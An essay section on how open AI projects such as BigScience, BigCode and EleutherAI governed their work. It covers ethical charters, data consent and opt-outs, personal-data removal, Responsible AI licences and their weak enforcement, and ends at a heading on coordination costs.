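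Timing further limited the charter's influence. Pistilli and colleagues argue that a project should discuss its values before development starts, but BigScience's volunteers drafted their charter while other groups were already working on the data and the model. The published text mentions more than 900 researchers, far more than the project had in its early months, and a legal hackathon in January 2022. That version therefore probably dates from the second half of the project, long after the founders had made the main choices about the model. Earlier drafts may have influenced some later decisions, but they can't literally have influenced "all processes".

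A small team, at least, can start earlier. Hugging Face's *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle* describes a charter that the company's multimodal group, which works on models that combine text with other media, wrote at the start of its project. This would have been harder for BigScience because most of its participants had not yet joined at that stage. If a few founders had written the charter in the first month, it could have guided more decisions, but nearly everyone else would have had to accept or reject it as written. Drafting the charter alongside the technical work also let BigScience's engineers check whether the commitments made technical sense.

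### Codes of conduct and community norms

BigCode had narrower concerns. Hughes and colleagues list three: the consent of the programmers whose code went into the training data, privacy, and the security of software that people write with the model's help. The security concern includes the risk that someone could use the model to produce malware. These concerns are easier to act on than "responsibility". A programmer can check whether the project removed their code, and a researcher can test how often a model suggests insecure code. Hughes and colleagues accept that such concerns sometimes conflicted with performance, but they report that the project more often addressed them with new tools and procedures.

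The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, later adapted BigCode's compulsory code of conduct for its own members. The Alliance's version has the same four levels of penalty as BigScience's code, and all three codes derive from the Contributor Covenant, a template for open-source projects. Such codes are a standard part of running a community. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (2026), a study of three open-source deep learning communities, puts a code with reporting channels and procedures for violations first among 33 recommended practices. Others cover testing, documentation and who may approve a change.

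A code of conduct is easier to enforce than a charter because it requires less. Most people can agree on whether a message was abusive but may disagree for months about whether a dataset is inclusive. However, everyone in a project could follow the code and still build something harmful.

EleutherAI relied more on informal norms. It had no formal membership, so it would have been hard to hold anyone to a charter. Newcomers could instead learn the group's priorities from its public discussions. According to Phang and colleagues, these included a section of the server for technical alignment research and reading groups for beginners.

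EleutherAI had no comparable charter but did far more alignment research than BigScience. The founders' interest in the subject, and the people it attracted, seem to have mattered more than any formal statement of values. This doesn't prove that charters are useless, since BigScience's charter never set alignment as a goal. Informal norms also leave ordinary participants with no agreed text to hold new leaders or funders to if they want to change direction.

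### Does an unenforced charter change anything?

A sceptic could argue that only the licence had any effect and the charter had none. Pistilli and colleagues cite Munn's *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022) for the criticism that ethical principles are often vague and detached from reality. They concede that many AI charters try to be universal and end up too vague to use, and that very few ethics documents explain how to achieve their goals. There is also a danger of "ethics shopping", in which people pick whichever principles suit them. BigScience is partly open to that charge, since three of its five intrinsic values were already in its founders' funding application.

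A charter can help people who disagree about values to agree on later documents, such as a licence. Pistilli and colleagues call the drafting a moral exercise, in which collaborators express their beliefs and negotiate over them. Suppose one volunteer wants to release a model without conditions and another would rather not release it. If both have accepted a charter that supports open release but takes account of the risks, they can move on to which risks matter and what conditions would reduce them. They may still disagree about why openness is good, but that disagreement need not delay the licence.

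This is plausible and doesn't require penalties, but it does require people to have used the charter in this way, and the published accounts contain no detailed example. The best evidence would be dated drafts of the licence and the data agreement, with participants' comments. Some of this may survive, because BigScience worked in shared documents, and Jernite and colleagues mention that the comment threads helped track disagreements. The reply would be strongly supported if people on opposite sides cited the charter and then settled on a clause, but if the important terms were already in place before anyone mentioned it, the sceptic would have the better case. The questionnaire results would also help, especially if objections led to changes.

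BigScience came closest to giving up something it wanted because of its values when it built its dataset. The data groups could have taken most of their text from one large web crawl, but they asked native speakers to help identify suitable sources and ended up with about 250. This took a lot of work and limited the number of languages. Jernite and colleagues attribute the choice to the data groups' own list of values, which drew partly on the charter, although the volunteers who cared most about data might have insisted on this approach anyway.

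Comparing projects with and without charters would also help, but BigScience and BigCode are a poor pair because Yacine Jernite and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis worked on both, and BigCode could start from a licence that BigScience had already negotiated. BigCode released its models under a similar licence without writing a charter of this kind, which suggests that a charter isn't necessary, but it may have benefited from BigScience's earlier argument about values.

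## Data governance

A language model can repeat passages from its training text, including names and passwords, and most of the people who wrote that text never expected anyone to train a model on it. Data governance means the rules and bodies that decide who may collect, hold, use, share and withdraw such text. BigScience wanted institutions to supply text under contract, whereas BigCode copied public code first and then let its owners withdraw it.

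### BigScience's plan for sharing text

BigScience's *Data Governance*, an outline written when the project had nearly 600 researchers, divides the main jobs between two kinds of institution. Data providers, such as the Internet Archive or a national library, would supply text that they owned or had access to. Data hosts would index it, serve it for at least a year and add any conditions that suited their region. One institution could do both jobs. The organisers were approaching possible partners in the United States, Japan, Kenya, France and Vietnam. They hadn't yet worked out how people could ask to have their own text removed.

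*Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) developed the design further. A newspaper that wanted to provide its archive, for example, would sign an agreement with a host, preferably one nearby that works under the same law. The host would clean the articles and let model developers use them, under terms that repeat every restriction the newspaper set and forbid the developers to pass the articles on. If someone objected to private information about them in an article, the host would have to remove it, and the developers might have to fetch a fresh copy after a fixed period. This only works if nobody can download the archive freely. A new body, the Data Stewardship Organization, would bring all the parties together and offer standard contracts to providers who couldn't afford lawyers.

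Under the draft contract between provider and host, neither side pays the other, and the provider has a lot of control. It chooses how widely the host may share the text, from no public access to release under a Creative Commons licence, and can require any resulting model to carry a Responsible AI licence. Either side can end the contract if it gives its reasons, 60 days' notice and a chance to renegotiate. Both must then stop using the data within 14 days and delete it. This doesn't affect anything already made from the data, which would include a trained model.

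The draft, which is only version 0.1, also has some unresolved problems. It grants the host an "irrevocable, perpetual" licence, yet it describes how to terminate the agreement. Disputes go first to the BigScience community, which wound down in 2022, although the agreement could last as long as the provider's copyright.

### What happened to ROOTS

According to *BLOOM* (2022), the main paper on the model, BigScience did not have time to fully establish its planned international data governance organisation before training began. It asked for permission where it could, for example from the newspaper *Le Monde* and from the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a large collection of scientific papers. It also kept the sources separate until late in the processing so that it could treat each one according to its own conditions.

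*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 62% of the dataset used to train BLOOM came from sources that participants had chosen and documented. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web text based on Common Crawl. BigScience added OSCAR partly because the chosen sources fell about a third short of the text it needed to make good use of its computing time. Leaving out web text would also have made BLOOM hard to compare with earlier models, which relied on it heavily. Native speakers set the cut-offs for filtering OSCAR in each of 13 languages, and the filters removed from 5% of the documents in Basque to 49% in Bengali.

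The 62% figure overstates how much of the text came with permission. Volunteers had proposed hundreds of websites, and BigScience took the pages from Common Crawl's archives. Much of the Chinese text came from WuDao, another web-based collection. "Chosen" here means that someone who knew the language thought the source was worth including. The people who wrote the pages had usually not consented to this use, and Laurençon and colleagues concede that finding the individual writers of crawled text to ask for consent is nearly impossible.

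BigScience was more careful about releasing the data than about collecting it. ROOTS consists of 498 smaller datasets, and BigScience offered direct access to 223 of them after considering their licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians. Users first had to commit to the project's ethical charter. Researchers who needed the full dataset could apply for it.

*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a search engine that lets anyone search all of ROOTS but shows only 128 words at a time, so that nobody can practically reconstruct the dataset from the results. People can look up their own names and flag text that infringes their privacy or copyright. But BigScience's governance structure operated only while the project did, so no standing body was obliged to act on the flags, which served mainly as material for research. Piktus and colleagues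 say the flags could be used to honour removal requests if a later project took over the same hosts and agreements.

### Selecting code by its licence

BigCode worked with public code on GitHub, where authors often attach a licence setting out how others may reuse their work. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team listed 221 million repositories (a repository holds one project's files and their history) and downloaded 137 million of them. Their software found no licence in more than 80% of the downloaded repositories. Code without a licence generally remains under its author's full copyright, even if anyone can read it.

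BigCode kept only code under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions. It excluded code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same terms, because supporters of these licences had argued that training could violate them. In BigScience's ROOTS dataset, a bug had instead restricted the GitHub code to files under the GPL.

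Hughes and colleagues give the size of the original collection as 102 terabytes in one place and 92 in another, but by either figure BigCode discarded more than nine-tenths of it to produce the 6.4 terabytes of The Stack. To measure the effect, Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on different versions of the Python code and tested them on 164 programming problems. With 100 attempts at each problem, the model trained on code under any licence or none solved 44%, compared with 37% for the model trained only on permissively licensed code. However, removing near-identical files had raised the permissive model's score from 27% to 37%, which matched a version of OpenAI's Codex of similar size. At least for small models, this cleaning raised the score by more than the licence rule lowered it.

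BigCode meant to include only permissively licensed code in its dataset, but it initially classed three copyleft licences as permissive and noticed only after finishing its experiments. It also kept a file if any repository containing it had a permissive licence, so restricted code could enter the dataset if a programmer had wrongly copied it into a permissively licensed project.

Hughes and colleagues' claim that BigCode kept only licences without an attribution clause also can't be right. They say it did so because a model can't reliably credit the programmers whose code it draws on. The most common licences in the collection, MIT and Apache 2.0 followed by a version of BSD, all require people who redistribute the code to preserve copyright notices. The Unlicense and CC0, which don't require credit, together covered only about 0.5% of the repositories. In the same governance card, they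 tell people who download The Stack to respect attribution clauses "when required", which would be pointless if there weren't any. BigCode addressed the problem of credit with a search tool that lets people check whether a model's output closely matches code in the dataset and, if so, whose code it is.

### Letting programmers opt out

Most programmers whose code was in the dataset had picked their licences before code models became common, so a permissive licence was weak evidence that they would accept the use of their code for training. BigCode therefore let them opt out. A programmer could enter a GitHub username into a web page called "Am I in The Stack" and see which repositories the dataset included. At first, programmers who wanted to opt out had to fill in a form and then post a request in a private GitHub repository to prove they owned the account. BigCode later cut this to two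 clicks, with an automatic check that the usernames matched. It also kept a record of valid requests so that the code wouldn't reappear in a later version.

Only a repository's owner could withdraw its code. Ownership was easy to verify, but someone who had written half the code in another person's project couldn't withdraw their work. Kocetkov and colleagues hoped to allow requests to remove single files and individual contributions later.

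Few people used the opt-out procedure. *SantaCoder* (2023) records nine requests by the end of October 2022, covering 299 repositories. BigCode had already excluded 161 of these because of their licences, and it removed the other 138. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that 44 people had opted out by the time BigCode prepared the data for that model. BigCode had downloaded about 13 million repositories under the MIT licence alone.

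Programmers who did not opt out of The Stack may not have consented to the use of their code. They first had to hear about the dataset, and BigCode had announced the opt-out web page only a few months earlier. From January to March 2023, members of the project consulted 50 people through interviews and workshops. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. They liked knowing what the dataset contained and having a choice. But the participants came mainly from North America and Europe, and were recruited through the Alan Turing Institute, an open-data event and a Mozilla festival, which probably attract people who like sharing their work.

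BigCode asked the people who opted out why they did. Some thought it unfair to use their code without paying them, or worried about legal liability if someone traced a model's output back to them. Others said their code contained personal information or was too bad to learn from. Several objected to the procedure itself because they wanted BigCode to ask before including anyone, an objection that even an easy opt-out can't satisfy.

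Hughes and colleagues acknowledge two problems that remained even after a successful request. Permissive licences allow copying, so the same code may survive in other people's repositories, where its author cannot remove it. And once a model has trained on the code, developers have no dependable way to remove a specific piece of information from the model's weights.

Old copies of the dataset cause a similar problem. BigCode planned to release a new version of The Stack every three months and required users to switch to the latest one, but people had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times by May 2023. BigCode also published the processed data used to train StarCoder. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a new model trained partly on that data. The data reflects opt-outs only up to 9 February 2023, so code from a programmer who opted out in March 2023 could still be in the training data of a model released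 three years later.

BigCode later loosened one of its rules and admitted code with no licence to the second version of The Stack, having excluded it from the first. Before that version's opt-out deadline in November 2023, 91 users and organisations opted out.

### Removing personal information

Programmers sometimes leave passwords or access keys in public code by accident. A model that memorised one could reveal it to a stranger, so BigCode tried to mask such details before training. It found that neither commercial software nor simple pattern matching, which looks for text shaped like an email address or phone number, worked well enough.

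BigCode had 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries mark the names, email addresses, passwords, keys and IP addresses in 12,000 code files. Hugging Face set the pay to be worth at least as much locally as $16.50 an hour in the United States. BigCode then used the workers' 22,950 labels to train a small model to find such details automatically. Researchers need approval to see the labelled files because the labels make the sensitive details easy to find.

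The detector reached an F1 score of 90%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are personal information, with recall, the share of the personal information that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector with 90% precision and 90% recall has an F1 score of 90%, but so does one with 99% precision and 82.5% recall, which would miss more than one item in six. For privacy, recall matters more, because masking a harmless word does little damage, while missing a password might do a lot. The F1 score also doesn't show whether the detector is better at finding names or passwords.

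BigScience volunteers built a tool that could recognise names and other personal details in more than 100 languages, but they couldn't test its effects and run it on so much text before their slot on the Jean Zay supercomputer. They fell back on pattern matching to mask personal details in the OSCAR web text. Piktus and colleagues found that the stored dataset still contained the original details, because BigScience had masked them only in the version used for training.

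### Collecting first: The Pile and LAION-5B

EleutherAI had far fewer controls on what went into The Pile, its 2020 text collection, but it documented the contents unusually well. Laurençon and colleagues took this documentation as a model for their own work, and point out that it included information about licensing and authors' consent. The Pile still included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate library without their authors' consent.

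In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights-holders, got the site hosting the Books3 dataset to take it down. By then Meta had used the dataset to train the first Llama model, and several authors had sued the company. The takedown made the books harder to find, but it didn't affect existing copies or models already trained on them.

Piktus and colleagues recall an earlier case, BookCorpus, a collection of books made without their authors' permission. Google used it to train an influential early language model. Its creators eventually withdrew it, but Jernite and colleagues list two later projects that set out to recreate it.

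LAION-5B was a more serious case. LAION had collected more than 5 billion links to web images and their captions, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 entries that appeared to link to child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset. No licence or consent form could have made these images acceptable, and volunteers couldn't legally look through them to check.

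LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its LAION-5B dataset, in August 2024. Child-protection organisations supplied lists of known links and digital fingerprints of known images, so LAION could find matches without opening the pictures. It removed 2,236 links, and people who held the old dataset could use the new one to clean their copies. This method only catches material that the organisations already know about. The lists existed before LAION built the original dataset, so checking against them then could have prevented much of the harm. The cleaned release did not change the image generators that people had already trained and downloaded.

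### Starting with permission: Common Pile and Apertus

In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, code, government documents and old books. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at the same size. This is good evidence that useful models don't need unlicensed text, but those Llama models were about two years old or more, and much smaller than the leading models of 2025. Open licences can also require attribution, so the Common Pile didn't solve the attribution problem BigCode had.

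The Swiss team that built Apertus, released in September 2025, wanted web text too, but also wanted to respect objections to its use. Websites can publish a file called robots.txt listing pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Many sites added rules against AI crawlers only after 2022, when Common Crawl and others had already copied their pages. If a site had since blocked AI crawlers, the team removed its pages from earlier crawls as well.

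Using robots.txt has two advantages over BigCode's procedure. Site owners don't need to have heard of Apertus, and a single rule can cover every developer willing to follow it. But robots.txt records only the site operator's wishes. Someone who posts on a forum has no say in its file, just as a contributor to another person's GitHub project couldn't opt out of The Stack.

The Apertus team also made the model less likely to repeat its training text. During training, the team left some tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, so the model was trained less to reproduce any passage word for word. For people who ask after release to have their personal data deleted, the team planned a downloadable filter that blocks those details in the model's output. The team advised users to download a new copy of the filter every six months.

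### Control after training

Selecting sources, honouring early opt-outs, masking personal details and filtering out dangerous knowledge all change what a model learns. Measures like these were the most effective the projects had, though they were imperfect and often rushed. BigScience gave up its better privacy tool to meet its training date, and BigCode's opt-outs protected only people who heard of the project in time.

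The surest way to remove someone's work from a trained model is to delete it from the dataset and retrain. The main StarCoder run took about 320,000 GPU hours, too many to repeat for one programmer. A project can hold removal requests until it trains its next model, as BigCode did, but this requires a next model and someone to maintain the dataset in the meantime, and BigScience had neither after it ended.

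Output filters and search tools can still help with a finished model. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can add a filter for all users at once. The Apertus project can offer filters after release but can't enforce their use, because everyone who downloads the weights has to install the filters and keep them up to date. The people who most want the blocked information are the least likely to do so.

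BigScience's original plan would have kept more control over the data. If developers could use text only through a host, the host could remove an item and stop serving the old version. BigCode let people download everything and relied on them to follow its terms, and the old opt-out date in *EngGPT2* shows how easily an outdated copy can stay in use. Hosting is the better design for a real right of withdrawal, but Jernite and colleagues acknowledge that it conflicts with reproducible research, which requires the text the model was trained on, including anything since removed.

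A restricted archive is a reasonable compromise. BigCode keeps its full original collection but lets only the project's stewards search it, for example to trace a piece of code to its source, and BigScience let researchers apply to see all of ROOTS. Rival companies that pooled safety data would need to agree on similar arrangements before sharing anything. A company could later stop supplying data and demand that its partners delete their copies, but this wouldn't remove what their models had already learned from the data.

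## Responsible AI licences

Once a model's weights are public, its developers can't cut off someone who misuses it. BigScience and BigCode tried to keep some influence through Responsible AI Licences (RAILs). These licences let people use, modify and share a model, but ban certain uses and require people to pass on the same bans with every copy and modified version.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the idea of responsible AI licences to 2018, four years before BLOOM. The "Open" in OpenRAIL means that the model is free of charge and that people may sell products based on it. The "M" in OpenRAIL-M stands for "model", because the licence doesn't cover the training data or the code.

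### The BLOOM licence

Paragraph 2 of BigScience's licence for BLOOM gives everyone a free, permanent and irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute the model, but an attachment forbids 13 uses. Some of these, such as breaking the law or exploiting children, were largely illegal already. Others are legal in many places, including giving medical advice and producing information for use in policing, courts or asylum decisions. Users also can't publish the model's text without stating that a machine wrote it.

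Paragraph 4 requires anyone who distributes BLOOM to include these bans in their own agreement as an enforceable term, provide a copy of the licence and mark any files they changed. Distribution includes offering the model over the internet, so a company can't avoid these duties by keeping the weights on its own servers.

The bans also apply to some models that contain none of BLOOM's weights. If someone trains a new model on BLOOM's output so that it performs similarly, the licence treats the new model as a derivative. Otherwise, developers could avoid the bans by using BLOOM to train a substitute.

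Paragraph 7 is less practical. It reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely and calls for users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but a downloaded model works without any connection to BigScience. BigCode later acknowledged that its own model had no built-in way to restrict use remotely, although a company hosting the model could cancel a customer's access.

The licence is also unclear about what happens to someone who breaks a ban. The copyright permission is "subject to" the licence's terms but also "irrevocable", and the only event that expressly ends any rights is a patent lawsuit. BigScience could argue that a violator no longer has permission, but the violator could argue that the permission can't be revoked.

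### BigCode's version

BigScience soon adapted the BLOOM licence for other models with few changes, but BigCode revised it more thoroughly for StarCoder. The full text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, differs from the BLOOM licence in several ways:

| Topic | BLOOM licence (2022) | BigCode OpenRAIL-M (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the model | Irrevocable, but subject to the terms | Conditional on obeying the bans |
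| Bans in later agreements | The same bans | The same bans, or similar ones with the same purpose |
| Documentation | Notices on changed files | The original documentation, plus an equally good or better account of any changes |
| Updates | Reasonable efforts to use the latest version | No such duty |
| Machine-written text | Disclosure in any context | Disclosure in public contexts |
| Medical advice | Banned | Banned if meant to replace a professional's advice |
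| Discrimination | Banned if intended or if it is the effect | Banned if intended |
| Malware | Not listed separately | Banned |

Making compliance with the use restrictions a condition of the licence solves much of the problem with granting an "irrevocable" licence. Under American law, someone who breaks a condition of a copyright licence may be infringing copyright, and the owner usually has stronger remedies for infringement than for breach of contract.

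The documentation rule usually concerns the model card. According to BigCode, the card for a fine-tuned StarCoder must cover the same topics as the original card, just as accurately, and explain what changed. This may be the licence's most practical duty, since it gives the next developer useful information and anyone can check whether the card exists.

BigCode also narrowed several bans, some of which had caught harmless work. When yjernite invited comments for BigScience in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher in linguistic steganography (hiding messages in ordinary-looking text) objected to the disclosure rule. A hidden message isn't much use if the text around it is labelled as machine-written. BigCode's rule leaves more room for private experiments, but several of its other bans depend on a user's intent, which is harder to prove than their actions.

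### From release to product

BigCode explains its licence with a simpler version of the following example. A small company fine-tunes StarCoder to write better Python and uploads the model. A programmer uses it in a coding assistant, which a business sells online.

A company has to accept StarCoder's licence before downloading the model, so it has had a chance to read the use restrictions. It may publish its own version under different terms as long as they include those restrictions, and it has to supply the original licence and proper documentation. The easiest mistake is to upload its version under Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions.

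Even a careful company could leave later users unaware that they must pass on the bans. Under paragraph 5, the company's new terms must include the bans but need not include the duty to pass them on. That duty appears in the copy of BigCode's licence that the company must attach, but a reader could easily assume that the new terms had replaced that licence.

The programmer sees the Apache label and has no reason to look further. Even if the label is correct, the programmer may put an MIT licence on the assistant's code and forget to mention the model's terms. The business then sees the MIT licence and writes ordinary terms of service, so its customers never hear about the bans, even though nobody tried to evade them.

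The duty to pass on a model's original licence is sometimes upheld. In *License*, Asaf-Yehudai asked the makers of a fine-tuned BigCode model to consider MIT or Apache because lawyers thought the existing licence could limit commercial use. A reply from Hugging Face explained that fine-tuned versions had to inherit the original model's licence. The exchange also shows a drawback of upholding this duty, since the licence was meant to allow commercial use but had put off someone who admired the model.

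### Is the licence valid?

A copyright licence permits something that would otherwise infringe the owner's rights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. Copyright requires human authorship, but an automatic process sets the weights, and a court could also treat them as purely functional. If nobody owns the copyright, people don't need permission to use the model, and conditions attached to that permission lose their force.

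BigCode prepared for this problem by making its licence a contract as well. Requiring people to click "accept" helps. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that American courts are often sceptical of linked terms that users may never have seen. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who gets a copy of StarCoder from another website, or trains a model on StarCoder output that a stranger posted online, may never have agreed to the licence.

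Henderson and Lemley add that some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows. Their analysis mainly concerns the United States, and courts elsewhere may decide differently. There is much less doubt that an agreement is enforceable when a few organisations sign it directly with one another, as rival companies sharing a model presumably would.

### Can anyone detect a breach?

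McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, describe tools for monitoring compliance as "severely lacking". Several of these researchers helped design RAIL licences, so they had little reason to exaggerate this weakness, though they were arguing for more work on such tools. Existing software can find code covered by a RAIL licence, but it is much less able to detect how people use that code.

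Some breaches are easier to detect than others. Anyone can check whether a public copy of StarCoder has the right licence and model card. If a company secretly used the model to screen asylum applications on its own computers, BigCode would probably find out only from a whistleblower or a journalist.

McDuff and colleagues suggest fingerprints, which identify a model even after modification, and watermarks, which mark its output. These could show that harmful text came from a particular model, but someone would still have to find the text and trace it to a user. Public complaint systems could help with that, especially for universities and small projects that can't afford to monitor their models.

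### Who would sue?

The BLOOM licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor. BigScience had over a thousand participants and no legal entity, so it isn't obvious who could sue or who would pay for the lawsuit. BigCode's licence refers to the rights owners or an entity they authorise, which could allow one of the project's two companies to act.

The duty to pass on the bans doesn't solve this problem. *Open RAIL M Unclear*, a 2023 blog post, notes that BigScience's general licence requires distributors to make the bans enforceable but not to enforce them, and finds it unclear who could do so. In the coding assistant example, the programmer would have the closest relationship with the business but little reason to sue a customer. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports the further objection that the original developer can't sue people who received the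 model from someone else.

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order over such terms, although some had suspended accounts on their own platforms. In May 2025, McDuff and colleagues still described the clauses as untested in court. People had widely violated the RAIL licence of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent, but no developer had sued them under the licence.

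In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used open models to make such images. The case relied on California law rather than a model licence, so the city didn't have to show that anyone had accepted BigScience's or Stability AI's terms. Henderson and Lemley generally prefer this approach, in which legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. A law can protect victims who have no contract with anyone, and it applies to people who never accepted a licence.

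Legislatures can also require particular licence terms. California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires certain developers to include a term that preserves a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This makes the developer responsible for acting, but revoking the licence doesn't delete copies of the model that have already been downloaded.

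### How common the licences are

RAIL licences spread quickly after BLOOM. McDuff and colleagues counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with such licences by the end of 2023. For their 2025 study, they collected licence information on 1.7 million Hugging Face models. Almost 650,000 of these had a licence. Of the licensed models, 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences and 12.1%, or nearly 80,000, had licences that restricted particular uses.

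These totals include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and some DeepSeek models, whose terms restrict use but don't come from BigScience. Many of the others are probably fine-tuned versions that inherited a licence. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, and the number of models has grown, but the share may have fallen by 2025. They had earlier reported that it passed 20% within 18 months of mid-2022, though they may have counted differently.

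The online generator for responsible AI licences gives a better idea of what developers choose for themselves. It includes ten compulsory bans and offers 15 optional ones. People made 308 licences with it in 14 months. Bans on disinformation were popular, and bans on warfare and physical injury were less so. The most common type of licence allowed only research use, which is much more restrictive than the BLOOM and StarCoder licences.

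Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions, a group that includes Llama and RAIL models. Gemma models, which made up 3.4%, came with a separate policy on prohibited uses.

On the whole, the companies with the strongest open models have not followed BigScience in restricting use through their licences. The list of most downloaded models covers many of the leading families, though the most downloaded models aren't always the most capable. Alibaba's Qwen made up 19.2% of the list, almost entirely under Apache 2.0. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek put use restrictions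 on its V3 model, then released R1, which became far better known, under the MIT licence.

### What survives downstream

James Jewitt and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada measured how often licence terms carry over when programmers build on a model, in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025). They started with 9,112 popular models, searched GitHub for Python programs that named one, checked that each program actually called the model, and compared the licences. Only 0.4% of the links from a model with an AI-specific licence led to an application with the same kind of licence.

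Researchers judged that 35.5% of all links between models and applications broke the model's licence. This figure depends heavily on the rules for comparing licences. When they used a European Union compatibility table designed mainly for ordinary software, the rate fell to 3.2%. Their own table treats dropping use restrictions as a violation, which is closer to what RAIL licences require.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. It found that AI-specific licences were kept in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. The rate was even lower for StarCoder, where 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence dropped the model's licence category. The study's sample differs from the earlier one because it includes only models that declare their training data, about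 7% of those on Hugging Face.

Both studies compare licence labels. They show that someone who looks at an application's licence will rarely learn about the model's bans, but not that 314 programmers used StarCoder for something forbidden. An MIT label may correctly describe a program's own code. Many of these programs download the model from Hugging Face, where users may still see its licence, and a programmer who shares only code arguably hasn't distributed the model.

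*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition of conflict in a study of 12,180 GitHub repositories and the models and datasets behind them. The team found at least one conflict in 52% of the supply chains, but they counted as conflicts missing licences and some combinations of MIT and Apache 2.0, which many programmers regard as compatible. They reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed 8 by publication. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licences.

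### The dispute over open source

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software doesn't allow a licence to exclude particular fields of work. Its 2024 Open Source AI Definition similarly requires that people be free to use an AI system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it. A licence that bans using a system for medical advice therefore doesn't meet the definition. The definition also requires the release of code, weights and information about the training data. Most open releases don't include the information about training data.

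There is little disagreement that these licences aren't open source. BigCode states that its licence doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, and *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) excludes OpenRAIL and Llama 2's licence for the same reason. The dispute is over whether developers should give up some open-source freedoms to discourage harm.

Linåker and colleagues recommend that universities default to licences that preserve all four freedoms. They suggest OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models, and advise governments to require suitable licences in the projects they fund. Their argument is practical: the models in their study had many different licence terms, which made them harder to reuse and combine. The study doesn't show that use restrictions fail, because the interviews didn't test whether the restrictions prevented any harm.

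There is good evidence that custom licence terms cause confusion. Wang and colleagues found that questions about what a licence means made up 21.1% of licence discussions about language models, compared with 3.6% for ordinary software. Some developers have also reversed their licensing choices. The Allen Institute for AI first released its Dolma dataset with use restrictions, then dropped them, which allowed it to release under Apache 2.0 the OLMo models trained on that data. Stable Diffusion's developers switched from a RAIL licence to an open-source one, then back to RAIL.

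Vague wording makes the problem worse. A ban on "harming others" could be very broad, since BigCode counts damage to a person's reputation or finances as harm. This might worry an honest newspaper using the model in an investigation, but it wouldn't worry a fraudster. BigCode acknowledges that broad bans are hard to interpret and that narrow ones miss dangerous uses. McDuff and colleagues want standard clauses, with exceptions for fields such as medicine, so that users and lawyers need to learn them only once.

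Defenders of these licences don't rely entirely on lawsuits. Pistilli and colleagues hope the bans will become a recognised norm in AI, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* acknowledges that even an unenforced policy can encourage responsible use. A written rule can also help an employee object to a project or give a hosting company grounds to remove it. PEReN, a French government centre for digital regulation, supports this approach, preferring very open models whose licences still forbid unethical use.

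The best argument for RAIL licences is that they set norms, but this makes the loss of labels more damaging, because people can't follow a norm they never see. Most applications built on StarCoder don't display its licence terms. The licences are probably most useful for discouraging activities that the law doesn't already forbid, in organisations that employ lawyers and care about their reputation. A hospital might decide against using BLOOM for diagnosis because of its licence, but a criminal making malware would ignore BigCode's.

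Better licence labels would take little effort. Jewitt and colleagues propose that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licences of a program's models and datasets beside the program's own licence, and warn developers when the licences conflict. For rights holders who need compliance, they recommend direct contracts or controlled access to the model. Either would give the model's developer a known user to hold responsible, but fewer people could download the model freely, and BigScience and BigCode released their weights so that people could do that.

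## Coordination costs

Coordination cost is the time and money people spend on aligning their work rather than doing it. It includes calls, status updates, introductions for newcomers and days lost waiting for another team. Charters, data agreements and licences took months of discussion, and the people writing them also had to keep up with the engineers building the model. Coordination and the work itself sometimes overlap, since a long argument about the wording of a charter is also part of writing it.

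Neither BigScience nor BigCode published a figure for its coordination costs. They published headcounts, rough estimates of staff time and the results of a small survey, which help to show where the time went but not how much of it coordination took.

### Counting the participants

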